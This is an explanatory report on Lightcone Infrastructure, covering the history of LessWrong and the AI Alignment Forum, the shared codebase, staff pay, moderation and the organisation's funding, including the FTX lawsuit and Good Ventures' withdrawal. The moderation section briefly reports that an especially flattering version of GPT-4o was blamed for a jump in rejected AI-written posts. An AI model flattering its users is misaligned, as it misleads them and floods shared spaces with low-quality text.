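# Lightcone Infrastructure and the AI Alignment Forum: who runs the forum and who pays for it

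## How did the LessWrong team come to run the AI Alignment Forum?

The AI Alignment Forum is a public website where researchers publish and discuss technical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to act as people intend. It opened in October 2018. Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, builds and runs both the forum and LessWrong, an older and larger discussion site on rationality and AI.

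Anyone can read the forum, but few people can write on it freely. According to the team's guide for users, *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), about 50 to 100 members could then post and comment without review. They came from research groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, and from those groups' collaborators. The team usually offers membership only once several existing members are excited about a person's work, so doing alignment research for a living is not enough. The bar is high partly because each member can also bring other people's writing onto the forum.

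Non-members take part through LessWrong. Members' forum posts automatically appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment on them. A member can also promote a LessWrong post or comment to the forum if they think it belongs there, and its author can then reply to comments on it there. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work directly to the forum. Each submission appears on LessWrong immediately, and the team decides within three days whether to accept it to the forum. If the team rejects it, the author gets at least one sentence of explanation. By three years after the forum's launch, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, so most of them must have contributed without being members.

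LessWrong also shows two scores. The main one, called karma, counts votes from both sites, and the other counts only votes from forum members. The forum shows only the members' score. Because the two sites share a database and a set of accounts, the forum can be thought of as a filtered view of LessWrong with its own front page, and its history starts with LessWrong's.

### The decline and rebuilding of LessWrong

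In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, began a group blog about human bias with the economist Robin Hanson and others. In 2009 he moved to a new community site, LessWrong, and filled it with a long run of daily essays called the Sequences, which drew a large readership. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the site's peak activity to 2011–13 and its low point to 2016–17. By then some users had declared the site dead.

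People disagreed about why LessWrong had declined. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that only Yudkowsky had been able to interest the same readers in its mix of topics, and that the better writers had since left for their own blogs while novices kept arriving. Oliver Habryka, who would soon take over the site, thought that nobody had the motivation, mandate and resources to stop the ordinary decay of a website. Volunteers maintained LessWrong in their spare time. The code was a copy of Reddit's from around 2009, and almost every developer who tried to work on it gave up, as the new team wrote in *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017).

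Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver, had taken on improving the site about two years earlier. He wrote in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017) that he lacked some of the core skills and never quite had the time to make it his priority. In 2017 he talked to Habryka, who joined and did most of the work from then on. Habryka and Ben Pace worked on the project full-time, while Graves provided part-time help and oversight from MIRI. So MIRI was already involved in LessWrong 2.0, the rebuilt site, a year before the forum existed.

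The new version opened for public testing on 20 September 2017. Graves promised that when the test ended, users with more than 1,000 karma would vote on whether the new code should take over the old address. If they voted no, he expected to turn LessWrong into an archive. The vote took place in March 2018, and the new site stayed. LessWrong now had a full-time development team for the first time, and that team reported in *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) that activity had recovered and held steady since the relaunch.

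### From MIRI's forum to a shared one

Alignment researchers already had a site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that MIRI had built it and maintained it for two years. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the researchers' site started somewhat earlier, around 2015. "Agent foundations" is MIRI's line of theoretical work on questions such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

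For several months the people behind the two sites discussed building a replacement on LessWrong's new code, and on 10 July 2018 they announced a test version. The LessWrong team gave its reasons in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018). The old site was difficult to maintain and hard for new researchers to join, and it served one school of thought, while the team wanted researchers from different schools to talk to each other. Open discussion on LessWrong had helped newcomers catch up with the research, but the researchers had some needs that a "semi-private forum" would meet better. As a compromise, the new forum's posts were automatically cross-posted to LessWrong, so specialists had a quieter place to talk and everyone else could still read and discuss their work.

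Some LessWrong users disliked this. One hated that the site now had "even more explicit status stratification", with special marks and votes for approved people, and asked the team to at least hide the marks, though the same user rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of special-purpose sections. Another hoped that every user could one day build such a filter, so that the forum would be just one setting among many. A contributor familiar with the old forum had more practical complaints, including many faults in the equation editor. Habryka answered most of them in the comments with workarounds or promised fixes, and the team later added a second way of entering equations. I think the clearest argument for the merger is that it gave MIRI's researchers a staff of web developers.

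The forum officially opened on 29 October 2018, after two months of open testing. MIRI published the announcement on its website as a guest post, and Habryka thanked MIRI for helping to build the project. The two teams copied over everything on the old forum, redirected its web addresses and planned to close it within weeks. MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski timed *Embedded Agency*, their introduction to agent foundations, for the launch, according to MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018). The forum also ran two introductory series from outside MIRI, Paul Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* and *Value Learning* by Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. It published about one post a day across the three series.

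The team's stated purpose was "to avert catastrophic outcomes from unaligned Artificial Intelligence". The team thought that two decades earlier it might have founded a journal or a conference, but a website allowed immediate publication and much faster peer review. A survey of 34 early testers suggests that they wanted a broader site than MIRI's. Asked to rate on a five-point scale how often they wanted to see each kind of post, they gave an average of 4.4 to theory in the style of MIRI or CHAI, 4.2 to machine-learning work in the style of OpenAI or DeepMind, and 2.2 to ordinary forecasting of AI progress.

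When the forum launched, the team was also talking to researchers at MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI about having a moderator from each organisation who could invite members, because people there knew the field better than web developers did. By 2021, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, an independent board with representatives of major research organisations oversaw the important decisions, while the LessWrong team did the daily work.

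### Learning the field from public writing

In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka (2024) described the forum's aim more concretely than anyone had at the launch. Before the forum existed, he wrote, the field depended mainly on personal conversations with a few core researchers, at the time those around MIRI and Christiano. He wanted people to be able to learn the field's core ideas from good written explanations and open discussion. He estimated that understanding the field from public material was basically impossible or took more than 200 hours in 2017, but would take 20 to 30 hours by 2020 with the best writing on LessWrong. He also quoted Shah's 2020 judgment that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

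These numbers warrant some caution. Habryka did not explain how he reached the hours and gave them in an appeal for donations, and the 2020 figure covers LessWrong as a whole. Shah's rating is more convincing because he gave it so grudgingly, though he had written one of the opening series and so was partly rating his own work.

In 2018 Alex Zhu, an independent researcher, published a long set of questions and answers on Christiano's research programme. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, said that reading it was the first time he felt he understood the whole programme, and that it was a major factor in his decision to work on the programme. Habryka argued that without the forum, Zhu might well have spent the same hours understanding Christiano, but Yudkowsky would never have read the result and nobody else would have seen Yudkowsky's reply. Christiano had his own blog, but he published *What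 Failure Looks Like*, one of his most influential essays, only on the forum. Habryka chose these examples, and some of the writing would surely have appeared elsewhere, but exchanges like these used to happen in private.

The reading list in *Welcome & FAQ!* is also out of date. One reader who arrived in late 2021 worked through it and found the first item, *Embedded Agency*, a confusing introduction. Another later complained that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The team agreed that it should update the list and said it would probably use any paragraph a reader sent.

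### The change of name in 2021

By 2021 the LessWrong team had taken on several projects that had little to do with either website. Habryka listed them that autumn when he announced the team's new name in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021). The team had spent a year building grantmaking software for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the software had helped distribute over $30 million. The team had also helped run hundreds of meetups, held a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people and opened a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Inside the organisation, "the LessWrong team" had come to mean both the whole staff and the few people who ran the website. Habryka noticed the problem when he used "LessWrong" three times in one sentence at a meeting.

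Habryka took the new name from physics, where a light cone is everything a signal sent from here and now could reach. To him it stood for how much of the future was at stake. He became chief executive, overseeing a site team under Ruby Bloom that worked on LessWrong and a campus team that would build places for people to meet and work. The idea for the campus team came from interviews with users, who kept saying they lacked collaborators and good feedback. Habryka concluded that a few more website features would not help much with either.

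The forum's website changed little. Habryka mentioned it only as one of the things the team had helped to build and run, and he gave it no staff of its own. Because it shares LessWrong's code, Bloom's team took it over in practice. In 2018 the forum had been one of two websites that took up most of the LessWrong team's attention, but three years later it was one of half a dozen projects, and Habryka, who had led its development, spent most of his time on management.

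### From a CFAR project to a separate charity

LessWrong 2.0 began in 2017 as a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills in workshops. CFAR handled the accounting, and because it was a registered charity, American donors could claim tax deductions for their gifts. By 2019 the team described itself as legally part of CFAR but fully autonomous in decisions about itself and the website.

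The change of name in 2021 did not change this arrangement. When a reader asked whether Lightcone was independent, the team answered that it was still the same legal entity as CFAR, with separate leadership and one person who filed taxes and expenses for both. In 2023 Habryka still called Lightcone a "fiscally sponsored project" of CFAR, meaning CFAR received money on its behalf.

By late 2024 Habryka was describing Lightcone as a registered 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity. Charity Navigator's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc* confirms that it is a separate Berkeley charity with its own tax number. The exact date of the handover is less clear. Lucido Data's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc*, a listing of tax data, covers only one year for the charity, 2024, and shows $1.6 million in revenue and no expenses. Lightcone certainly had expenses that year, so either the listing is incomplete or CFAR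 was still paying them while the new charity began to collect donations. The separation probably took effect in stages around 2024, some seven years after the project began.

Three institutions stand out among the funders of the CFAR years, and all three appear in the EA Forum's account of LessWrong's funding up to July 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly Tallinn's money, on the advice of a changing group of recommenders. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommends grants to several donors, above all Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until FTX collapsed in November 2022.

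### Lightcone today

Lightcone still runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Its other large commitment is Lighthaven, a conference campus in downtown Berkeley that it bought with a mortgage. It renovated the campus's seven buildings and holds its own conferences and writing residencies there. It also rents them out, and said in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* that it charges less for projects it thinks are good for the world. Lightcone also designs websites for other people's work. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Lightcone's staff said in *Our 2026 Fundraiser* that they were working on a sequel. They also built the site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. *Open Thread 413* on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, lists two more sites, AI Lab Watch and *Deciding to Win*,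 a report on how the Democratic Party could win elections.

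## Who maintains the forum, and what does the work cost?

The team behind LessWrong writes and repairs the software for the AI Alignment Forum, which has no developers of its own, and answers its users' questions. *Welcome & FAQ!* refers readers to LessWrong's guide for help with the editor, voting, notifications and moderation, because the two sites share almost all their features. Users with other questions are also given a LessWrong email address.

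### One codebase for several sites

The software is open source and began as LessWrong's code. The EA Forum adopted a copy in 2019, and JP Addison was practically its only developer in the early years. According to *Who runs the Forum*, the LessWrong team wrote most of the code, and Addison then carried it over to the EA Forum. In 2021 the two teams merged their copies into one codebase and named it ForumMagnum.

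Ruby Bloom of the LessWrong team compared ForumMagnum to an engine and the websites to cars in the comments on *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, an essay about the software's design. Nobody works on ForumMagnum for its own sake. Developers build every site from the same stock of components, most of which work the same way everywhere. Some behave differently depending on the site, and each site has its own front page and visual style. A developer who wants a change on only one site adds a switch that enables it only there.

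So a repair to LessWrong's editor will usually repair the forum's editor too, at no extra cost, and a new fault in LessWrong's editor can also affect the forum's. The forum has few parts of its own, mainly its front page, the members' score and the closed membership. Managing membership takes some judgment but apparently not many hours. In the discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the team explained that it does not answer applications individually but looks at them when it next decides whom to invite. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator recalled going through a batch of old applications before an event and approving three or four people.

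Lightcone has published no separate budget or staff list for the forum, and any estimate of its cost would depend on how one divides the expenses it shares with LessWrong. Lightcone would save very little by taking down the forum's front page. But a standalone forum would need its own engineers, servers and moderators, and might cost a large part of what LessWrong costs. Habryka has written that he would love to have a small dedicated team doing more ambitious things with the forum, but that he struggled to find people he trusted and to manage even the staff he had.

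### A small staff of generalists

Lightcone grows slowly. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that he had hired about one person a year, which brought the core team to seven by late 2024. Few members have fixed roles. Habryka wants everyone to be able to do almost any job in the organisation, so that Lightcone can change direction without changing its staff, and he prefers writing software to hiring people for routine tasks. The people who built LessWrong later managed a renovation of Lighthaven that cost about $6 million.

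The people who know the forum's code may be busy with other projects. In 2025, for example, Lightcone built the website for *Deciding to Win* in a week, with about three all-nighters.

Replying to a reader in late 2024, Habryka guessed that LessWrong would take about 65% of the generalists' time in the coming year, though he warned that this might change drastically. He estimated the work at roughly four people and $800,000 in labour, plus $120,000 for servers. A year later, a staff member described a smaller effort in the comments on Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal, saying that most projects have one or two people and that often only one or two core members focus on LessWrong. Both accounts could be true if the others help part of the time. But the team also worked on *AI 2027* and two other outside websites in 2025, so the 65% forecast may well have been too high.

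### What the staff earn

Lightcone's policy is to pay about 70% of what a person could earn in industry. When Habryka announced the policy in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, he expected salaries to start at $150,000 plus healthcare, and was open to paying $315,000 to someone who could make $450,000 elsewhere. Several readers praised him for publishing the numbers, while others objected to the lower pay. One argued that the policy creates a perverse incentive because the more a person shares the organisation's values, the less Lightcone pays them. A defender of the policy compared the job to planting a hedge between two gardens, where a landscaper who also wants the hedge shouldn't charge the neighbour the full rate. Another pointed out that many nonprofits pay even less.

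By late 2024 readers were complaining that the pay was too high. An anonymous commenter calculated that the 2025 budget of about $1.4 million for six core staff came to $230,000 each, and asked whether Lightcone had considered halving salaries. Habryka replied that $230,000 was the total cost of an employee, including payroll taxes, insurance, office space, food and laptops, and that salaries were about 25% lower. In another thread the team gave a median salary of about $160,000 and an average of around $190,000, which is somewhat higher than Habryka's reply implied. The chief technology officer's salary of about $300,000 pulled up the average.

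For six to eight months of 2024, Lightcone's staff earned on average half their usual salaries, or about a third of what they could have made in industry. Habryka gave up his salary entirely, and at the end of 2023 he had donated about $300,000 of his own money. He did not think the pay cut could last, and expected to lose people if it did. At the end of 2025, Lightcone still described its policy as paying roughly 70% of industry salaries, but it had not given raises for quite a while and pay had been drifting below that level.

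### Rebuilding the software in 2025

The largest engineering job of 2025 was cleaning up the site's code. Years of additions had left it so tangled that the programs developers now use to write code had trouble navigating it. The team simplified much of it and moved the site to Next.js, a common framework for building websites, which Lightcone already used for its other projects. The work took about eight staff months, which cost around $150,000 at $230,000 a year per employee.

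Habryka acknowledged that the move to Next.js was controversial among Lightcone's staff, but wrote that the site was faster than ever and that coding agents worked much better with the new code. A commenter who knew the work replied that the site had probably been slightly faster after the clean-up and before the switch to Next.js, though it was still faster than before the whole effort. If so, the speed gain came from the clean-up, and the case for Next.js depends on whether it makes later work easier. Etherington (2026), from the other team that used the code, wrote in *EA Forum Update* that LessWrong had made the switch with some extremely large AI-generated changes and that it seemed to have worked out nicely.

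The other large job was moderation. Language models now send hundreds to thousands of people a day to LessWrong as a good place to talk about AI, and they also help people write unwanted posts. The amount of new content more than tripled in 2025, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. The number of rejected posts jumped in March, which Habryka blamed on an especially flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Moderators still have to look through the submissions, since some newcomers might become good contributors.

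The team rebuilt its moderation screen to work like a fast email program and added automatic detection of AI-written text. Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that the new screen cut processing time by roughly 40%. If that saving applies to each submission, three times as many submissions would still take about 1.8 times as much work as before, which fits Habryka's remark that the workload had gone up drastically.

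The AI Alignment Forum's closed membership keeps most of this off its pages, but the same few people still have to review what non-members submit. The team also built a new feed for LessWrong's front page that picks old and new posts for each reader. Habryka was not satisfied with it and thought it showed too many old posts.

### Language-model tools and the EA Forum's departure

In late 2024 Habryka said that one of the top projects he wanted to work on was building AI tools for research and writing into both LessWrong and the forum. He imagined an editor that would point out unclear passages, and tutors that would explain an author's ideas to readers. Authors could then read the tutors' conversations with readers and correct the tutors' mistakes. Administrators already had a tool that suggested how a half-written post might continue. When Habryka got stuck, he would generate five to ten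 continuations, look through them for ideas, delete them all and carry on writing.

The team had also tried a glossary that used a language model to explain technical terms. One developer admitted that the first version wasn't quite right, but argued that tools like this could let people start reading in an unfamiliar field without first learning the basics. If it worked, the forum would probably benefit more than LessWrong, because the forum's posts are harder.

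The team stopped after about two months of experiments. Habryka thought a really good tool would take a huge amount of work and be obsolete within a year. At the end of 2025 he judged that the models had become good enough, and he put building the tools at the top of his list for 2026 if donors gave more than Lightcone needed to keep running.

The EA Forum stopped being a partner in 2026. In June Etherington announced that it was moving to its own new codebase, also built on Next.js. The first pages to move account for a little over 80% of its traffic, and the team expected the rest to take another 12 to 18 months. By June the EA Forum had less than one full-time engineer. *EA Forum Update* describes the old code as slow to repair and expensive to host, with crashes that took a long time to fix. Etherington did not think LessWrong's solution would have suited a site with such different needs.

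This is a loss for LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong already had a section for short, rough posts, but it was too buried to attract much discussion. The EA Forum's team worked out how to show such posts on the front page without making them feel too important, and LessWrong did the same. Habryka said in 2024 that the redesigned section, together with a list of popular comments, held close to 40% of his favourite writing on the site. The loss is probably small, though, because a team with less than one engineer was unlikely to produce many more ideas of this kind.

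### How much money does a forum need?

One reader of the 2024 appeal had no use for Lighthaven and concluded that Lightcone was raising about $2 million a year "to run a web forum". A graph in the appeal seemed to show about 4,000 users a month. The reader excluded roughly half of them as students, lurkers and others unlikely to pay, and calculated a cost of $1,000 per remaining user per year. By comparison, the Something Awful forums ran on a one-time fee of $10 to $25 and some advertising. The reader still gave $200, about five times what they would have considered sensible for any other site.

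Both figures in this calculation were wrong. Habryka apologised for the graph, which showed monthly averages of weekly figures. About 10,000 people used the site each month while logged in, or around 230,000 including those who only read. The $2 million was too high because it covered all of Lightcone's work. LessWrong itself cost a little over $1 million a year, or about $100 for each logged-in user and a little over $4 for each monthly reader.

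Even without that figure, a million dollars is a lot for a forum. A commenter on the 2025 appeal thought a website of this size could run on a tenth or even a hundredth of the money. Habryka replied that he knew of no site that did anything similar for so little. He wrote that one could install ready-made forum software and skip moderation, but that this generally fails, and that internet forums have been declining for decades.

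The commenter's figures look too low. The commenter took LessWrong's cost to be $1.4 million, and a tenth of that would pay for the servers and almost nobody to look after them. A hundredth would not pay for the servers, at least not without engineering work to make them cheaper. But this doesn't show that the site needs four people.

The EA Forum has faced the same complaint. When its budget was about $2 million a year, someone asked in *How much is spent, total, on the EA forum each year?* why it cost so much when some Reddit moderators handle a hundred times the traffic for free. The answer was that the budget had been much smaller before 2022, and that a single developer had done a lot of the work between 2018 and 2021. But the LessWrong team was writing most of the code at the time, so those years are not good evidence that a forum can be run cheaply. The Reddit comparison has a similar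 problem, because its moderators use software that a company pays for.

### Maintenance or development?

Some of Lightcone's supporters doubted that further development was worth paying for. In 2024, one researcher who used LessWrong every day thought the site was already immensely valuable, but that new features might make it worse. The researcher thought the interface was getting busier and readers needed fewer distractions. Habryka posted pictures of the same page, taken a year apart, to show that it had become cleaner, and the researcher was partly persuaded. Another donor thought that moderation and the quality of posts mattered far more than web design. Habryka replied that most of LessWrong's traffic goes to posts more than a year old, so how the site helps people find them matters a great deal.

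Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, also suspected that extra money would do less for LessWrong than for most of the organisations he funded, because users write most of the site's content. He guessed that returns diminished perhaps three to ten times more steeply, and called this "a very made-up number".

A donor who had given $100,000 the year before made a more radical proposal in 2025. One or two people would run LessWrong, mostly just keeping it going, while the rest of the team left to do research or build something new. The donor had little enthusiasm for most of Lightcone's newer projects and thought its staff could do better work elsewhere; the aim was not to save money. Someone at Lightcone replied that the team occasionally considers putting LessWrong into maintenance but keeps deciding against it. But if it is often the case that only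 one or two core members focus on the site anyway, the proposal was closer to existing practice than it sounded.

Habryka's main argument against slowing development is what happened to the first LessWrong. It had moderators and people who kept the servers running and fixed bugs, but without substantial development it fell into disrepair surprisingly quickly. For example, it largely missed the move to mobile phones. In 2024 he predicted that the current site would slowly die within three or four years if development slowed a lot. He expected AI chat systems to be the next shift like the move to mobile phones, and guessed that ChatGPT or Claude already sent the site 15 to 20% of its new users, though he had no measurements and little confidence in the number.

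This is only one case, and the site was losing its best writers while its volunteers struggled with the code. In the comments on *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, one longtime user recalled that a single person had created hundreds of accounts to vote himself up and other people down, and that the moderators' tools could not stop him. The user thought this made a rewrite necessary rather than just desirable. The episode is a good argument for having somebody on hand who can change the code, but it is weak evidence about whether that takes two people or four.

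Two paid engineers with a codebase they had just cleaned up would be in a much better position than those volunteers. LessWrong's revival supports this, since it began with only two full-time staff, though they did not have to deal with a flood of AI-written posts. The EA Forum's experience shows the risk of having fewer than two engineers. Its team said that with one, it left bugs unfixed for longer and had very little time for long-term improvements. Yet with less than one engineer, it has started on a new codebase.

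The AI Alignment Forum could probably get by with few new features, as long as the editor works and somebody deals with submissions. But the team tells most people who want to join that they should post on LessWrong first, so if LessWrong declined, the forum would have trouble finding new members.

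## Which institutions paid for Lightcone, and why did most of them stop?

Most of the institutional money for LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum came from Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). By the end of 2024 only SFF was still giving, and Lightcone could expect half of what SFF's recommenders proposed. Because the two websites share staff and code, a grant for LessWrong in practice also funded the forum.

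### Open Philanthropy's first withdrawal

In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million over two years in general support for Lightcone, to spend as it saw fit. The grant description mentions LessWrong and the shared offices but not the forum. The grant came under Open Philanthropy's programme for building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. The forum's main funder was therefore paying for it as community building rather than as alignment research, which mattered two years later.

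In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work, a final payment that gives an organisation time to replace a departing funder. Open Philanthropy had therefore begun to withdraw from Lightcone about a year before the decision that ended its support, though it kept funding the part that maintains the forum.

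Habryka told his side of this in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, a 2024 post by Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive. Habryka had asked for money to develop and run Lightspeed Grants, a programme through which donors other than Jaan Tallinn could give to similar causes. He wrote that after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy unexpectedly told him it would fund only LessWrong, without having asked how much the other projects would cost. He came away with a strong sense that the staff thought his grantmaking work was a waste of time and money. This especially annoyed him because the work was meant to make the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

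One commenter found the refusal natural, arguing that Tallinn could pay for the tools since he wanted to give away his own money, and that a programme funded by Open Philanthropy would hardly be independent of it. Habryka agreed that the decision wasn't crazy, but said that years of discouraging remarks from Open Philanthropy's staff had done more harm than the refusal.

Habryka later argued that none of Lightcone's past funders had come to think it less cost-effective. This doesn't fit well with his own account of 2023, in which Open Philanthropy's staff apparently decided that some of Lightcone's work was not worth funding. His claim is more believable for LessWrong and the forum, which they kept funding. He may doubt that the staff were free to decide even in 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, he has argued that Moskovitz's concern for his reputation increasingly constrained Open Philanthropy's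 grants from the middle of that year. Open Philanthropy disputed this in a written response.

### FTX's money and the lawsuit

Lightcone probably received around $3.4 million from the FTX Future Fund, since the settlement was $1.7 million and Habryka has written that Lightcone paid back about half of what it had received. FTX's bankruptcy estate alleged that almost $5 million had gone to Lightcone, including a $1.5 million grant that the FTX Foundation approved on 3 October 2022, about five weeks before the bankruptcy.

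The estate also counted two payments of $500,000 made to a title company for a deposit on the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became Lighthaven. It alleged that the payments were a loan and that there was no evidence of repayment. Habryka says FTX never gave Lightcone money directly for Lighthaven, though it encouraged the team to expand aggressively. Both accounts could be true if he does not count a loan paid to a third party as a gift to Lightcone, which would also explain part of the gap between the two totals.

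PacerMonitor's copy of the court docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), dates the lawsuit to 13 May 2024. FTX Trading and four related companies sued CFAR, Lightcone, a separate company called Lightcone Rose Garden and the FTX Foundation in the Delaware bankruptcy court. Their main claim was fraudulent transfer. American bankruptcy law lets the estate of an insolvent company recover money it gave away in the two years before it failed, if it got nothing of similar value in return. The recipient need not have been dishonest, so charities that had accepted FTX's donations in good faith were exposed too.

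In 2023 Habryka was already warning potential donors that FTX's creditors might demand money back, and one reader worried that saying so in public would invite a lawsuit. The two sides settled before the end of 2024. Legal fees came to another 15% of what FTX had given, or roughly $500,000. After the settlement and the fees, Lightcone had kept about a third of the money, most of which it had presumably spent long before. Habryka also put most of a year's energy into the defence.

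Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million for the settlement as an advance on future donations. When SFF's recommenders propose a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay only half of it until the unpaid halves total $1.29 million, which will take about $2.58 million in proposed grants. He chose $1.29 million instead of the full $1.7 million because he thought it fairer after the negotiations with FTX, so about $410,000 of the advance was in effect a gift.

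The same rule applied when SFF agreed to match individual donations to Lightcone at the end of 2025. Lightcone had applied for a match of 25 cents on the dollar and got 12.5 cents. Habryka expected the advance to be almost paid off if the appeal reached its target.

### How SFF chooses its grants

SFF distributes money once or twice a year through the S-Process, which Lightcone helped design and wrote the software for. Recommenders, usually people Tallinn respects, read the applications and estimate how much good the first dollars would do for each applicant and how quickly the benefit of each additional dollar would fall. They then discuss the applicants and revise their estimates.

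Tallinn and any other funders similarly enter how much money they would like to entrust to each recommender. The software combines all these judgments into a proposed set of grants, which the funders can adjust. Recommenders don't have to agree on an applicant, so one who is very enthusiastic can direct a lot of money to an organisation the others have little interest in.

Under this design, recusals cost Lightcone money. SFF is strict about conflicts of interest, and Lightcone's staff are friends with many of the people who tend to become recommenders. Historically, about half of the recommenders have had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone. On a panel of six, for example, three recommenders could support Lightcone, while all six could support an applicant without friends on the panel. The recommenders who know Lightcone's work best are probably also the most likely to be recused, although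 some of them might have been too generous.

Lightcone thus receives grants through the S-Process, which it helped to build. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that the S-Process had distributed over $100 million in five years, for SFF, for the Future of Life Institute and through Lightspeed Grants. His best guess was that it had doubled the good done by each dollar. He was more confident of an improvement of 20 to 30%, but he gave no evidence, joking that the proof was too long to fit in the margin.

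He has been careful about similar conflicts elsewhere. He did not feel comfortable applying to Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran. As of late 2024, Lightcone had also never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, where he spends 10 to 20% of his time helping to choose grants. Lightcone has applied to SFF, however, and recusals only partly address that conflict, because even a recommender with no ties to Lightcone uses software written by an applicant.

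That risk is probably small, since people enter the judgments and could notice a strange result. Lightcone's dependence on Tallinn is a bigger risk. He funds SFF and helped pay for the settlement, and FTX's complaint alleged that a Singapore company he owns lent $20 million towards the hotel purchase.

### A sixth of the old funding

In late 2024, Habryka made a very rough calculation of how much funding Lightcone had left. Two of its three large funders from 2022 had dropped out completely, which left a third of the funding. Half of that would go towards the FTX settlement, leaving one sixth.

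The calculation assumes the three funders gave equal amounts and leaves out individual donors. It also compares a temporary reduction with a normal year, because SFF's grants should return to full size once the advance is paid off. Lightcone's spending fell less steeply, from about $8 million a year to $3 million, partly because individuals made up some of the shortfall. Without them, by this calculation, Lightcone would have had a sixth of $8 million, or about $1.3 million, which is barely enough to run LessWrong and the forum.

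### Good Ventures' decision in 2024

FTX's funding ended with its bankruptcy, and SFF's grants shrank because of a debt. It is harder to explain why Open Philanthropy stopped, because the money was still available and many of the staff still wanted to give it. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, announced that it would withdraw from "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area.

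Good Ventures gave lack of time as the reason. It had expanded quickly, and each new cause took more of its leaders' energy than they had planned for. They now wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, ones they felt "more bought in" on. The foundation stressed that it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It conceded that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

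Neither organisation published a full list of the areas it was dropping. Berger gave one example, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which his staff had hoped to explore. A commenter added the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. The important item for Lightcone was "rationality community building". According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for an organisation that did almost any of this, even if it was a small part of the organisation's work and the case for the rest was strong. He found the exact boundary confusing but had little doubt that it excluded Lightcone.

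The forum therefore lost its largest funder, although it had done nothing to offend that funder. AI safety remained one of Good Ventures' priorities, and Moskovitz wrote that it deserved more of his attention. But the rule applied to whole organisations, and Lightcone runs LessWrong and Lighthaven as well as the forum.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz spent hours answering critics under Berger's post, especially Habryka. He explained that his energy was limited and that every cause he funded took some of it, which was harder when he lacked conviction. Insect welfare, for instance, cost little money, but after long thought he still wasn't convinced that it should come before chickens, cows or pigs. The number of small areas like that kept growing. He said he had deferred to others for years, until it became too much.

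Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did with his money. He wanted "agency over our grants" and was tired of learning that he had paid to give somebody he loathed a platform. He objected in particular to what rationalists call decoupling, which means judging a person's ideas on one subject separately from their offensive opinions on another. He thought it had become a purity test that drew in people with fringe opinions. One commenter thought he meant a controversial guest at Manifest, a forecasting conference held at Lighthaven, and argued that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. Moskovitz replied that rationalists were the ones who made room for such people, even when they hosted other groups' events.

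Several people suggested that Moskovitz put some distance between himself and the grants, for example by endowing an independent organisation that would choose its own. He had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him it was naive. He had learned the same lesson in San Francisco, where many people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but in 2019 he had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported him.

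Habryka asked for a narrower rule. Because Lightcone worked on AI risk, Moskovitz could let Open Philanthropy judge it by its effect on AI risk, whatever he thought of rationalists. Moskovitz answered that he had started with "a scalpel", but that he had not been able to tell, when a grant was made, whether he would come to regret it. He said he had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust the community by default, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either. He preferred to give up some value rather than remain responsible for the community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (a good expected effect on the world).

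### Was it about reputation?

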